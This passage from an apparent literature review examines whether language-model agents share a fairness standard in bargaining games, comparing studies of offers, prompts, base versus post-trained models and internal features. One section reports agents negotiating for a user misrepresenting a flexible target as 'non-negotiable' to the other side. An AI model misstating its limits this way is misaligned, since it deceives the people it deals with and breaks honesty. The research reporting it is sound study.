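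Wealth also affected the models' offers more than people's. Andersen's group found no significant effect among people, but nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees. In regressions that also include a second version of the prompt, the drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 for the rest. Sharing less of the new money because one already has some is hard to reconcile with any familiar idea of fairness. It could also cause problems between companies, because an agent given its company's bank balance might change its offers for a reason the other side can't see.

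### Whether the models repeat published results

Araujo and Uhlig used the reasons the models gave for their offers as evidence that the models copied little from published experiments. In most of them, the main concern was that the offer would be refused. Mistral, for example, advised a person to give an AI 9 dollars out of 10 to make sure it accepted. The models mentioned fairness mainly as a way to get an offer accepted, and many still used the word when a larger sum or a different opponent had moved their offers away from an equal split. Some also misused game theory, calling the game zero-sum or describing a very generous offer as a Nash equilibrium.

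That conclusion about copying may be too strong. Polachek and colleagues print two samples of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and both draw openly on published experiments. One includes the claims that people often reject offers below 20 per cent and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40 per cent, and ends with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. The prompt had asked for a human-like answer, which encourages references to such experiments, and two samples can't show how common they are. But Araujo and Uhlig limited most of their models to short answers, and a remembered result can influence a model's offer without appearing in its answer. They also warn that a stated reason does not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. If memory of the same experiments explains some of the agreement between models, that agreement may not extend to divisions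 that no well-known experiment covers.

### Simultaneous demands

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models from seven developers 38 games, including the demand game. The rate of cooperation, averaged over ten games, ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the ten are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. The rest include contributing to a common fund and harvesting from a shared resource. Cooperation in these games is different from fairness, since a model could refuse to cooperate in all ten and still ask for exactly half in a bargain.

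The models differ much less in bargaining itself. Anthropic's models offered between 40 and 50 per cent in the ultimatum game and demanded between 32 and 41 per cent in the demand game. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more, though Affonso gives no figures for them. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent.

Average demands in that range should produce few clashes, but two agents that each ask for between 32 and 41 dollars out of 100 leave between 18 and 36 dollars unclaimed. Those demands also fall short of the pass mark. An agent that could count on the other side to ask for no more than 41 would do best to ask for 59, so a company would gain by giving its agent a greedier standard. The Anthropic models don't seem to follow one rule in both games. A proposer that offers 40 to 50 per cent keeps 50 to 60,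 well above what the same family of models claimed when both sides had to name a demand at the same time. Caution about a clash might explain the gap. If so, the low demands depend on what the models expect the other side to do, and could rise once the models learned that the other side was cautious too.

Affonso also reports that the models converge in coordination games, where both sides gain by making matching choices, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent. One of these games resembles a disagreement over standards, since each player prefers a different option and both get nothing if they choose differently. But the rates combine this game with others in which the players' interests coincide, and with one in which they are directly opposed. Even the best model failed about one time in seven, so similar scores don't mean that the models coordinate well.

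The design limits what these figures can support. The nine most capable models, including four of Anthropic's six, played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, once per program in each game. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, did play each other, with five trials for every pair and game. Affonso argues that cooperative models are no less demanding when they bargain, and gives a cooperation rate of 70 per cent as the example. His evidence is the demands models made when playing each other, but none of those models cooperated more than 57 per cent of the time.

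Most games also ran for ten rounds, and the models could see the full history. An offer may therefore reflect the prospect of future rounds as much as an idea of what is fair. In the cooperation games, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Two companies' agents might meet only once, with no future rounds to consider.

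### Size and release date

Models from the same developer can make very different offers. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, while the model that Polachek and colleagues call GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent under instructions that argued for giving as little as possible. (Their appendix lists this model under the identifier of the original GPT-5, and "Opus 4.1" under that of Claude Opus 4.5, so some of their labels are probably wrong.) The prompts also differed in other ways, so size may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is consistent with Affonso's results on cooperation, where GPT-5 Mini scored 6.3 per cent and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 48.4. Anthropic's small Haiku models scored about 40 per cent and its larger ones about 70. A company that uses a small model to save money may therefore have an agent that negotiates very differently from that of a company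 that pays for a large model from the same developer.

Larger models are not always more generous, however. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the two smallest of the six models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, made the highest average offers. These two also differ from the rest in developer, age and training, so a comparison of six models can't isolate the effect of size.

Behaviour also differs between older and newer models. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, the average ultimatum offer rose from 2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among OpenAI's models it rose from 22 per cent for GPT-4 to 35 for GPT-4o and 45 for the model labelled GPT-5.1. Affonso found that cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for 2.5 and 56.8 for 3. At OpenAI it fell eightfold between mini models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 for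 a later mini model. The 33-fold fall he describes is between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano (1.5 per cent), which is a smaller model.

Small updates can also have large effects. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 48 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 36 per cent, although cooperation rose across versions of Google's Flash models. All four models faced the same kinds of fixed opponents, and the margins of error within each pair do not overlap. Nobody has shown that offers and demands change as abruptly as cooperation does, but a company that measured a rival's agent last year would be unwise to assume that this year's version follows the same standard.

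### More recent results

Three papers from the second half of 2026 provide mixed evidence on convergence. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of twelve models made ultimatum offers that matched the human average of 40 per cent. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models disagree with each other, because the other eleven could all have missed the human average by making the same offer, such as half.

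*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a centipede game, in which two players take turns to pass or end the game. Whoever ends it takes 75 per cent of the resource and leaves 25 per cent for the other player. In one version, the players get half each if both keep passing to the end. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took the 75 per cent on most of their turns, while GPT-5.1 always passed. In another version, both players get nothing if they keep passing to the end, and there GPT-5.1 became much more likely to take the larger share in the second half of the game. Passing requires trusting the other player not to take the 75 per cent next, so the game measures trust and foresight as well as fairness. Even so, the small models again behaved differently from the large one, and the two OpenAI models differed from each other.

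*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, July 2026) provides the best evidence for a common tendency. It repeats Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30 and 47 per cent, close to what people offer, and none showed the extremes seen among the six models in the original experiment. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of those six on a laptop, and Gu describes the earlier models as research-grade, so some of the earlier disagreement may have come from the choice of models. But the sixth, GPT-5 mini, a commercial product, made the lowest offers of all.

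A range of 30 to 47 per cent could still lead to large losses. An offer is not the same as a fairness standard, but suppose each product offered what it considered a fair share for the responder. If the product that offers 30 per cent were paired with a responder whose standard was 47 per cent and which followed the graded refusal rule, they would lose at least 24 per cent of the value on average.

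## How the answer changes with the prompt

Researchers wrote the prompts, the text a model receives before it answers, for all of those offers and demands. In practice, companies will write different prompts for their own agents. If rewording the prompt shifts a model's offers, as changing the sum or the opponent often did in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, two companies that buy the same model may still have agents with different fairness standards.

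### Varying one thing at a time

To test prompt robustness, a tester keeps the model and the division fixed and changes one feature of the prompt, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages), the character the model plays, its goal, the language, or whether it has a user to consult. The tester then compares how much one model's answers vary across prompts with how much answers vary across models.

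Variation across prompts matters even if every model reacts to prompts in the same way. Suppose two models both demand 50 dollars out of 100 under one prompt and 60 under another. A tester who always gives both models the same prompt will conclude that they agree. But if each company picks one of the two prompts at random, the demands will add up to more than 100 dollars in three meetings out of four.

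More generally, suppose standards vary across models with variance $\sigma_M^2$ and across prompts for a given model with variance $\sigma_P^2$. If two companies choose their models and prompts independently, the difference between their agents' standards has variance

$$2(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_P^2).$$

With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across models and 10 across prompts, the difference between two agents has a standard deviation of about 14.8 points. Making all the models identical would reduce it only to 14.1.

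A tester needs to try two kinds of change to the prompt. Some changes, such as a new phrasing of the same rules, should make no difference to an agent that has a fairness standard. Others are orders, such as "get as much money as you can", which an obedient agent will follow.

Many experimenters repeat a single prompt instead, which is a poor substitute. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording and the rest from chance. If a tester collects $n$ answers, with $k$ for each wording, they are worth about

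$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. When $\rho$ is 0.9, a hundred answers to one wording tell the tester barely more about the model than a single answer would. A hundred answers spread over ten wordings are worth about 11.

Forcing models to answer in whole numbers can also hide disagreement. If two agents are dividing 10 dollars and each puts its fair share at 5.40, both will round to 5 and appear to share a standard. In a real deal, one would offer the other 4.60, and under graded refusal they would lose about 15 per cent of the value.

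### Wording and system prompts

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models from eight companies play the dictator game. To avoid relying on one wording, they wrote ten neutral versions of the game by hand and ran each ten times. They tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one of these at a time and leaving the others at a default. The default was 10 dollars and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Four of the system prompts were empty or very short, and four came from the chat products DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

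Most of the models typically gave half, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When they didn't give half, they usually gave more, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which favoured itself more often than the others did. The short system prompts made little difference to any model but Mixtral.

The longer product prompts had larger effects, although they were written for general chat, not bargaining. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made several models noticeably more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's prompt changed little. Einwiller and colleagues list Llama and DeepSeek among the models that became more generous, but elsewhere write that Llama's splits did not change significantly and that DeepSeek's stayed close to half in every setting. The effects on Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini are therefore safer evidence that a system prompt can change what a model treats as a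 suitable gift, even when the prompt doesn't mention money.

The models typically gave the same answer, but they responded differently to neutral changes in the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half in almost every version, so a partner could rely on it for a roughly even split however the user phrased the task. Gemini's gifts varied widely with small changes in wording. It gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, while people tend to give a smaller share.

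### Characters and languages

An earlier experiment varied the character instead of the system prompt. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) had ten models play the dictator game 10,000 times each. Each trial used a random profile that included age, gender, education, income and personality type. Ma also varied the stake and whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards.

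Most models gave either nothing or half, with few answers in between. People also often give nothing, but only about 17 per cent of them give exactly half. When a model's answers cluster at two amounts like this, changing the prompt may change how often the model switches between them, rather than slightly raising or lowering its gift.

The same profile had different effects on different models. Several Gemma and Llama models gave more when the profile had a higher household income, while Qwen2.5 72B gave less. The relationship between the players had a more consistent effect, with eight of the ten models giving more to a stranger they would meet later. GPT-4o's gifts did not change significantly with age, education, income, gender, marriage or personality type. Ma counted this against GPT-4o because he wanted to know whether models behave like the people they portray, but it is an advantage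 for a bargaining partner that has to predict the agent.

These results describe models from 2024, and the figures for the weakest ones are unreliable. Ma kept only the trials in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which left 96 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. His profiles gave no direct instruction about money, which may be why they had smaller effects than the openly selfish characters that Ferraz and colleagues used.

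None of these experiments compares languages. Human responders in different regions refuse different offers, so a model may draw on different bargaining habits in Japanese than in English. If so, two agents built on the same model could disagree because their companies operate in different countries.

### Instructions to be greedy, fair or selfless

A company is more likely to give its agent a goal than a personality type. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told proposers and responders to be greedy, fair or selfless, and tried all nine combinations. Each of six models played 450 ultimatum games against itself. The players had up to five rounds to divide 10 dollars. After each refusal the proposer made another offer, and if the responder refused all five, both got nothing. Refusing an early offer therefore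 cost the responder nothing as long as it accepted a later one.

When both players were told to be fair, they agreed in every game, usually in the first round, and split the money equally. But when nothing distinguishes the two sides, telling them to be fair is almost telling them to split equally. The models also followed the other instructions, at least in how they described their own opening moves. Proposers told to be greedy described their strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games, and those told to be selfless described theirs as generous in 740 of 899.

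The greedy proposers finished with 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70, based on a rough reading of the human evidence, and suspect that training for cooperation keeps models from being fully greedy. The responders' refusals may also have lowered the figure, because a proposer cannot keep 70 per cent if the responder won't accept 30.

A smaller follow-up with four newer models supports that explanation. The table shows the share that greedy proposers kept when they reached a deal. Each range covers two versions of the prompt, with ten games for each. Only one version included an instruction to reason about both players before moving.

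| Model | Responder told to be fair | Responder told to be greedy | Responder told to be selfless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50–51% | 49–50% | 55–85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47–48% | 58–80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 89–90% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56–74% | 66–83% | 67–78% |

Yadav and colleagues say Opus 4.8 proposed an equal split to fair and greedy responders, but their scores suggest that it did so only at the end. Its opening offers were all within the range they expected of a greedy proposer, and the games lasted about five rounds. The offers that fair responders refused were $2.50 below half on average. So Opus followed the instruction to be greedy, was refused repeatedly, and settled for half when another refusal would have left both sides with nothing.

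For the three larger models, the prompt mattered much more than the choice of model. Their shares were all between 47 and 51 per cent when the responder was fair or greedy. Making the responder selfless raised Opus's share by about 40 points. GPT-5.4 nano didn't follow this pattern and kept well over half in most conditions.

Generous instructions also delayed or prevented deals. A selfless Opus proposer that did not reason first eventually gave all 10 dollars to a fair responder, but this took 4.6 rounds on average because the responder kept refusing offers that favored it too much. With GPT-5.4 nano in those roles, only three games in ten ended in a deal.

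### Reasoning about the other player

The main experiment also compared five ways of choosing a move: answering straight away, reasoning step by step, considering the model's own aims, considering the other player's aims, and considering both. Yadav and colleagues report that thinking about aims, which psychologists call theory of mind, brought the models' behaviour closer to what the researchers expected of people.

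Considering the other player's aims brought proposers' opening offers only about 2 cents closer to the expected range than answering straight away did. Reasoning step by step did worse than both, leaving offers 16 cents further from the range than considering the other player's aims and 14 cents further than answering straight away. The gain was larger for the offers that responders accepted. Considering both players' aims brought these about 50 cents closer than answering straight away.

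Those estimates treat all 2,700 games as independent, although the games were ten repeats of each of 270 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning method. When Yadav and colleagues accounted for this repetition, seven of the eight significant effects of reasoning method were no longer significant. The effects of telling a proposer to be greedy or selfless remained significant.

Reasoning may still matter in particular pairings. In the follow-up, a greedy Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 85 per cent against a selfless responder when neither side had to reason first, and 55 per cent when both considered each other's aims. Each figure comes from ten games.

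An earlier version of the paper reported that greedy proposers behaved more like greedy people when they abandoned greedy strategies. A correction in October 2026 withdrew that finding, which came from comparisons with combinations that never occurred in the games.

### When a user is present

Most bargaining experiments give the agent a fixed description of what its side wants and no further instructions. A real user may check in, object to an offer or ask for more. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this involvement in 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games. In each negotiation, the same model acted for both sides. In half of them, one side also had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, whom the agent could consult in private and who had to approve the final deal.

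In one game, the agents took turns proposing how to split 100 dollars. The side with a user did better with all eight models, by 17 to 33 per cent and by 26 per cent on average. Pan and colleagues express these gains as percentages of the highest average payout in the game. If the agents would have split the money equally without a user, the average gain means that the side with a user got about 67 dollars. Across all seven games, the average gain was 13.7 per cent. There was no significant gain in two games in which players divided several kinds of item.

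The advantage came from what the user contributed. A passive user who answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain, and one who gave guidance at the start and then became passive produced about half the full gain. In a further test with four of the models, the gain was just as large when the agent already had all of the user's private information, so it did not come simply from the user telling the agent something it didn't know.

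Agents with a user also made smaller concessions in most games and misrepresented how flexible they could be. In one negotiation, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented a preference as a fixed limit in 17 per cent of negotiations when they had a user, compared with 3 per cent when they didn't. Exaggerating in this way had little connection with how much they earned, but it makes an agent's standard harder to infer from its claims, because a firm demand may come from a company's real policy or from the agent's exaggeration.

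The size of the effect depends on which model plays the user. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in the 100-dollar game, the gains for three models were 5, 12 and 15 per cent, compared with 21, 23 and 31 per cent for the same models when GPT-5.6 Terra did. Human users might push harder than either model, or not push at all. All the negotiations were in English.

### No standard, or a default that gives way

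These results could mean that models have no fairness standard and just react to the prompt, or that they have a default, usually half in a simple division, that instructions can override. Neutral rewordings are the better way to tell which is true. An agent with a default should behave the same when "Bitcoin" becomes "BTC" but change when told to be greedy. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed that test, so it is hard to say it has any standard. Claude 3 Haiku's steady gifts fit a default much better, though nobody has shown that it also holds to half as a responder.

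Results from the larger models in the follow-up by Yadav and colleagues also hint at a default. Even when both sides were told to be greedy, they settled at or very near an even split. This may have been because half is an obvious point of agreement rather than because the models were applying a fairness standard.

Even a reliable default does not determine how agents from different companies will deal with each other, because each agent is deployed with its company's instructions. Company A can replace the default by adding a sentence to the prompt, which takes far less work than training an agent to pursue profit. The race to set the standard could therefore take place entirely in prompts, between two copies of the same model.

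Whether company A would gain depends on the other agent's instructions. Against a responder told to be fair, greedy proposers built on the three larger models ended up with 50 or 51 per cent, no better than asking for half. Against a selfless responder, they kept as much as 90 per cent. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, the agent without a user had a description of its interests but no instruction to insist on fairness, and it did worse than a copy of itself that had an active user. Those agents do not meet the pass mark, because either company would gain by adding an active user while the other had none. If both added one, they would still have only 100 dollars to divide, so they could not both get more than half on average.

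## Whether the agreement comes from pretraining

Some models seem to default to a 50-50 split in simple division tasks, though instructions can override this. If the default comes from pretraining, untested models should show it too, but if it comes from post-training, any developer could remove it in their next release.

Singh (2026) treats the question as settled in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, which presents a system that recommends settlements to two negotiators. Singh writes in the literature review that fairness in language-model bargaining "emerges from pretraining rather than from an explicit guarantee", and cites *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bhattacharya, Svedas and colleagues, 2025) for this. Elsewhere in the review, Singh cites the same work for a different claim, that current models struggle with commitment and legitimacy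 when the stakes are high.

The opening of the original abstract describes live versions of the ultimatum game and Nash bargaining, and doesn't mention pretraining. Games between post-trained models couldn't show that the agreement comes from pretraining, because those models have gone through both pretraining and post-training. Singh gives no figures or further argument for the claim, so the citation is not a good reason to believe it.

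### What would show that pretraining is the cause

Attributing the agreement to pretraining requires testing base models from several developers, along with the post-trained version of each. The base models must divide money in similar ways to one another, and the models must remain similar after post-training.

| Base models | Post-trained models | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | Pretraining creates a common standard and post-training preserves it |
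| Different | Alike | Developers post-train towards similar goals |
| Alike | Different | Pretraining creates a common standard and post-training breaks it |
| Different | Different | Neither stage creates a common standard |

Base models are hard to test because they continue text instead of answering questions. Given the rules of the ultimatum game, a base model might write a second exam question instead of making an offer. A tester can avoid this by ending the prompt just before the number, as in "I offer the other player $", and reading the probability the model assigns to each possible offer. The earlier text still affects these probabilities, since a good base model should continue a story about a miser with a small offer. The tester therefore has to try many framings and use the same ones for every model.

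Nobody seems to have published this comparison across developers for divisions of money. Chan and colleagues came closest. In their stories about sharing, larger versions of GPT-3 favoured cooperative-looking options more only if they had been instruction-trained. That points to post-training, but the models are old and come from a single developer.

Similar post-training goals, rather than pretraining, could explain the agreement. Human raters would probably prefer an equal split to a demand for 90 dollars out of 100, so several companies could arrive at the same default separately. Affonso suggests, without testing it, that shared text makes models similarly competent while post-training determines how cooperative they are.

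Models may also learn the default from each other. Developers often train one model on another's answers (distillation), and the web now contains a lot of model-written text. A new base model could pick up the habits of older assistants during pretraining. This would produce the pattern in the first row of the table even if human writing alone did not favour an equal split. Testing base models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would help separate the two causes.

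Published bargaining experiments are another possible source, and they too would make base models agree. To check, researchers can change the game so that the published results no longer apply. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, did this with GPT-4 by adding a third turn to the ultimatum game. This reverses the usual roles, since the second player makes the last proposal and the first player decides whether to accept it.

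GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that it had learned the rational moves for the standard game but did not fully apply them to the longer one, where it was less likely to accept smaller offers. People behave in much the same way. Recognising the standard game may therefore have hidden a tendency in GPT-4 to refuse unfair offers. Memory of published work could push a model towards or away from fair behaviour, depending on whether it recalls the experiments or the theory.

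### Predicting what people accept

The largest comparison of base and post-trained models in bargaining measures how well they predict what people do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining games, a person and a language model took turns making offers. The people saw only a name such as Alice and did not know that they were playing against a model. The other games involved haggling over a price, deciding whether to trust a seller, and playing ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

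For each decision a person had made, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the conversation up to that point, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. A base model won a comparison if its probabilities correlated more closely with the human choices than those of the model it was paired with. The researchers excluded pairs that gave unusable answers or in which both models predicted badly. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining.

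The prompt format doesn't explain this. Base models still won about five times as often as their partners when both received the same plain text. They did just as well when both received the chat format, which developers use for post-trained models and which the base models had never learned.

In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models won by 61 to 32, but from the second round on, the base models won by 82 to 4. Post-trained models also won 57 of 71 comparisons on simple games that people played only once, and their predictions there were closer to Nash equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training biases models towards how people ought to behave. This bias helps when a decision is simple and has no history, but it hurts once people begin to retaliate or return favours.

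A model might correctly predict that a person will refuse 20 dollars out of 100 and still accept 20 dollars itself. The scoring method also doesn't measure the acceptance threshold, because a correlation stays the same even if every predicted probability of acceptance is 30 percentage points too low. A model could therefore score higher in its comparison while badly overestimating how much money people insist on.

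The study also did not compare base models from different developers. Two models can each correlate at 0.7 with human decisions without correlating with each other, because each may capture a different part of what people do. All 120 pairs consist of models with publicly released weights, so the results may not apply to closed models such as GPT and Claude.

The study suggests that base models carry detailed information about how people respond to offers over a whole negotiation, and that post-training changes how much of it appears in their output. Pretraining is therefore a plausible source of a fairness prior. However, the usual evidence for such a prior comes from one-shot games, and the study's first-round results show post-training bringing predictions closer to textbook solutions in that setting. Agreement between models in one-shot games may therefore owe more to post-training than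 agreement in a long negotiation would.

### How feedback training tilts a prior

Shapira and colleagues explain their results with a formula for training on feedback. The developer rewards the model for answers that raters like, but also penalises it for moving too far from where it started. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability of answer $x$ before this training, $r(x)$ the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best the model can do is to give each answer the probability

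$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Actual training only approximates this ideal, and it usually starts from a model that has already had some instruction training, not the raw base model.

Suppose the starting model proposes an equal split 40 per cent of the time, and all its other proposals earn the same reward as each other. If raters prefer the equal split, so that its advantage in $r/\beta$ is 2, its new probability is

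$$\frac{0.4\,e^{2}}{0.4\,e^{2}+0.6} \approx 0.83.$$

If the equal split has a disadvantage of 2 instead, its probability falls to about 8 per cent.

Suppose companies A and B both start with this model. Before feedback training, their agents would both propose an equal split in 16 per cent of meetings. If both companies reward the equal split by this amount, the share rises to 69 per cent. If A rewards it and B penalises it, the share falls to 7 per cent. The same pretrained prior can therefore lead to agreement or divergence, depending on what each company rewards.

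Strong feedback can also create agreement between models that started far apart. If one model proposes an equal split 40 per cent of the time and another only 10 per cent, an advantage of 4 raises them to about 97 and 86 per cent. A tester therefore can't work out the prior from the post-trained model alone. A model that proposes an equal split 83 per cent of the time might have started at 40 per cent with an advantage of 2, or at 8 per cent with an advantage of 4.

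A strong prior makes a default harder to replace. If the starting model demands 60 dollars only 1 per cent of the time, a developer needs an advantage of about 6.8 to raise that to 90 per cent. Starting from 40 per cent, 2.6 would be enough. But the developer chooses both the rewards and the strength of the penalty, so a strong prior doesn't rule out a greedier standard. Singh cites an older example from Lewis and colleagues, who trained negotiating programs on human dialogues in 2017. Further training to maximise reward destroyed the balance between the two sides' results.

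*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) challenged the assumption that better reasoning leads post-trained models to rational, unbiased and convergent strategies, based on results from three multi-turn bargaining games. Without results from the corresponding base models, though, nobody can tell which stage of training caused the differences between the models.

### Trees, metaphors and other open questions

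Researchers have traced similarities between models' answers through the stages of training in much more detail outside bargaining. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and to pick any English word. Most models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. *Oak* made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and *hammer* made up 95 per cent for tools. When the models could pick any word, they chose *serendipity* 46 per cent of the time.

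One answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total in 28 of the 96 cases. Models also agreed more than people did in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. The most common answer's share averaged 69 per cent among models and 36 per cent among people. The human data came mostly from American students around 2004, who had listed as many examples as they could, so the two groups did slightly different tasks.

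Word frequency alone doesn't explain agreement on this scale, because the favourite answer was the most common word in ordinary writing in only 14 categories. Potatoes come up more often than carrots, for example, yet only 4 of 828 answers named a potato as a vegetable. So even if pretraining gives models a common fairness standard, counting how often human texts mention an equal split isn't enough to identify it.

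Parikh tested open models whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, to find where the agreement begins. The base models already leaned towards the common answers. They ranked the overall favourite first among roughly six popular answers in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

Instruction training then had the largest effect on the models' answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it raised the share of answers that matched the favourite from 23 to 54 per cent, and later stages barely changed that share. Some of this rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The model ranked the favourite first equally often before and after instruction training, but assigned it a higher probability afterwards.

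The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose *serendipity* in 199 valid answers, but after instruction training the model chose it 14 per cent of the time, more often than any other word. The instruction data included artificial examples of a tool that returns random words, and the tool returned *serendipity* most often. Parikh treats this link only as a correlation, but a post-training dataset still seems a likelier source of this model's tendency than human writing in general. If several developers used similar data, their models could share a tendency that none of the base models had.

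Models built on the same base can also give different answers. DeepSeek derived two versions of its V3 model, V3-0324 and V3.2, from one pretraining run. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 cases, and V3.2's answers were on average only about a third as likely as V3-0324's to match those of other models. Most of that gap arose because V3.2's answers varied more. With only eight answers per prompt, some of the 40 differences will also be due to chance. But V3.2's variability would still matter in bargaining, because a partner would face demands that changed from one meeting to the next.

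### What instruction training can add

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had four post-trained models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. They also found strong sameness after instruction training alone, when each model's answers to a question already read like paraphrases of one another. Further training made the answers only slightly more alike. They argue that this sameness starts in the base model. Because the study measured how closely each model agrees with itself, it provides little evidence about whether models from different developers agree.

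Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors come closer to showing a cause. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a small amount of instruction training, including 30 examples of how to write a metaphor, none about the five topics they later tested. The trained model still used one image especially often for most of those topics, such as a river for time.

They then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the model's most frequent image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of later metaphors. When it used the sixth most frequent image, that image appeared in 1 to 12 per cent. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no lasting effect, and the model continued to use river metaphors.

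Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction training can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That is too strong, because the model learned the unlikely image for time when the training data included five to seven copies of the example, which made up less than 1 per cent of the data. By analogy, one example of a proportional split might not shift a model that prefers equal splits, but a company that wanted a model to negotiate proportional splits would be unlikely to use only one example.

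These studies make a shared fairness prior more believable, because they show that base models can favour particular answers before anyone trains them to be helpful, but they do not show that such a prior exists. Models can agree on an equal split of 100 dollars because it is symmetric, a reason that does not apply to *oak*, so they might still disagree when the sides contribute unequally.

A fairness standard is also a rule that covers many cases, so a one-word answer can't show which rule a model follows. Agreement in the census was among the lowest when models were asked to name a virtue, the category closest to ethics. They gave the most common answer, *honesty*, only 23 per cent of the time.

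Companies also have more reason to change an agent's fairness standards than its preferences over trees. If an agent would earn its company 10 dollars more under a different fairness rule, the company has a reason to train it to follow that rule. Nobody profits from an assistant that says *elm* instead of *oak*, so that preference may survive post-training because no developer wants to change it.

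### Altruism inside one model

Another approach is to look for what produces fair offers inside a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, in the dictator game. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4 per cent of the money on average. It gave 49.1 per cent when the prompt called it a generous decision maker and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it a selfish one.

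Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components called features that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. Some promoted words such as "equal" and "split", and others promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

To test whether these features affected the gift, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set some of the features to their values under the selfish one. Changing those that were more active in reasoning tasks than in quick judgements lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equal number of features from outside the two groups. The features therefore help determine the size of the gift.

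Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences between the two prompts into a single adjustment, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three number puzzles, so it did not simply push every number up or down.

The same adjustment also changed the model's behaviour in games it was not designed for. In the trust game, where a player invests money and relies on someone else to return part of the profit, the model's average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent when the researchers added the adjustment and fell to 2.8 per cent when they subtracted it. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept.

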